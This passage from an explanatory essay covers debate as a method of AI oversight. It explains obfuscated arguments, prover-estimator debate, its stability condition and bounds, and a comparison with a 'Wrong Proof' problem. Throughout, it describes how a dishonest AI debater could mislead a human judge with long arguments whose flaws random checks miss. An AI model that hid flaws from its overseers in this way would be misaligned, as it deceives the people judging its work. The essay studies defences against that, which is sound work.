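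The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones may also be long and depend on every step. Checking one step rarely tells the two apart, because almost every step in a dishonest argument is also correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw when its conclusion is false. The argument must therefore be fairly small, or so robust that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. As with Lossy-Code, random checks work only when flaws are common.

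### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into q subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover splits that subclaim, and the estimator's new probabilities settle the bet. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet.

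Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that this is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, which averages to zero. Betting that it is too high also averages to zero. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more about where the flaw is than the estimator's probabilities reflect.

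The theorem covers questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that can be checked step by step with the help of human judgement. An honest prover that debates for d rounds earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, whatever the estimator does, under two conditions:

- The prover can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up.
- The argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

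A prover that answers only a fraction p of questions correctly earns at most p/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η on average against a suitable estimator, where η can be any positive number. This bound holds even if neither condition is met, so an obfuscated argument doesn't help a dishonest prover.

Stability distinguishes arguments that combine many pieces of evidence from arguments that need every step. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority of the studies find this. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim fails with probability at most 20%, however the errors are related, so ρ = 4. A proof that needs all 12 of its steps, each with the same 5% chance of being wrong, fails with probability at most 60%, so ρ = 12.

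Training takes fewer debates when ρ is smaller. With five rounds and ρ = 4, a useful training signal takes on the order of 4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1,000, debates. If the opponent instead picked one of 12 subclaims at random in each round, catching a single flaw would take about 250,000 debates.

But the bound on the estimator's size is weak. For questions of length n, the estimator may need a circuit of size O(q2<sup>3q</sup>nd<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>) that can query the prover's strategy at every gate. If η is a tenth of the honest prover's reward in this example, the expression in brackets is about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> times n. The proof also constructs the estimator using the right answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training would find it.

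The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. A version from July 2026 corrects the error.

### How far the comparison with Wrong Proof goes

The link between Wrong Proof and debate is only a comparison, since neither Goldberg and Papadimitriou nor Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem that connects them. It helps explain why knowing that an argument is wrong may not help a debater find the error. In the factoring example, we can combine the honest debater's proof that a number is composite with a list of claims that no smaller number divides it. The result contains a contradiction, and every faulty line gives a factor. A debater that could always find a faulty line could therefore factor any number. To write the list, the dishonest debater doesn't need to know the factors either.

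In Wrong Proof, the visible contradiction shows that a flaw must exist, but the judge of a debate doesn't know whether the argument contains one. Deciding whether it does is NP-complete for long arguments described by circuits. Debates also use ordinary language, for which there may be no formal rule that settles whether a step is valid. The reductions to Wrong Proof show only that some arguments are hard to check, whereas a designer needs to know which arguments AI systems will produce in training. The physics debates are better evidence on that point, though they involved people.

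Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve Wrong Proof, because the estimator can win without naming a faulty line. The drawback is that an honest prover may also lose if it can find only unstable arguments. Long mathematical proofs are a typical example, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.
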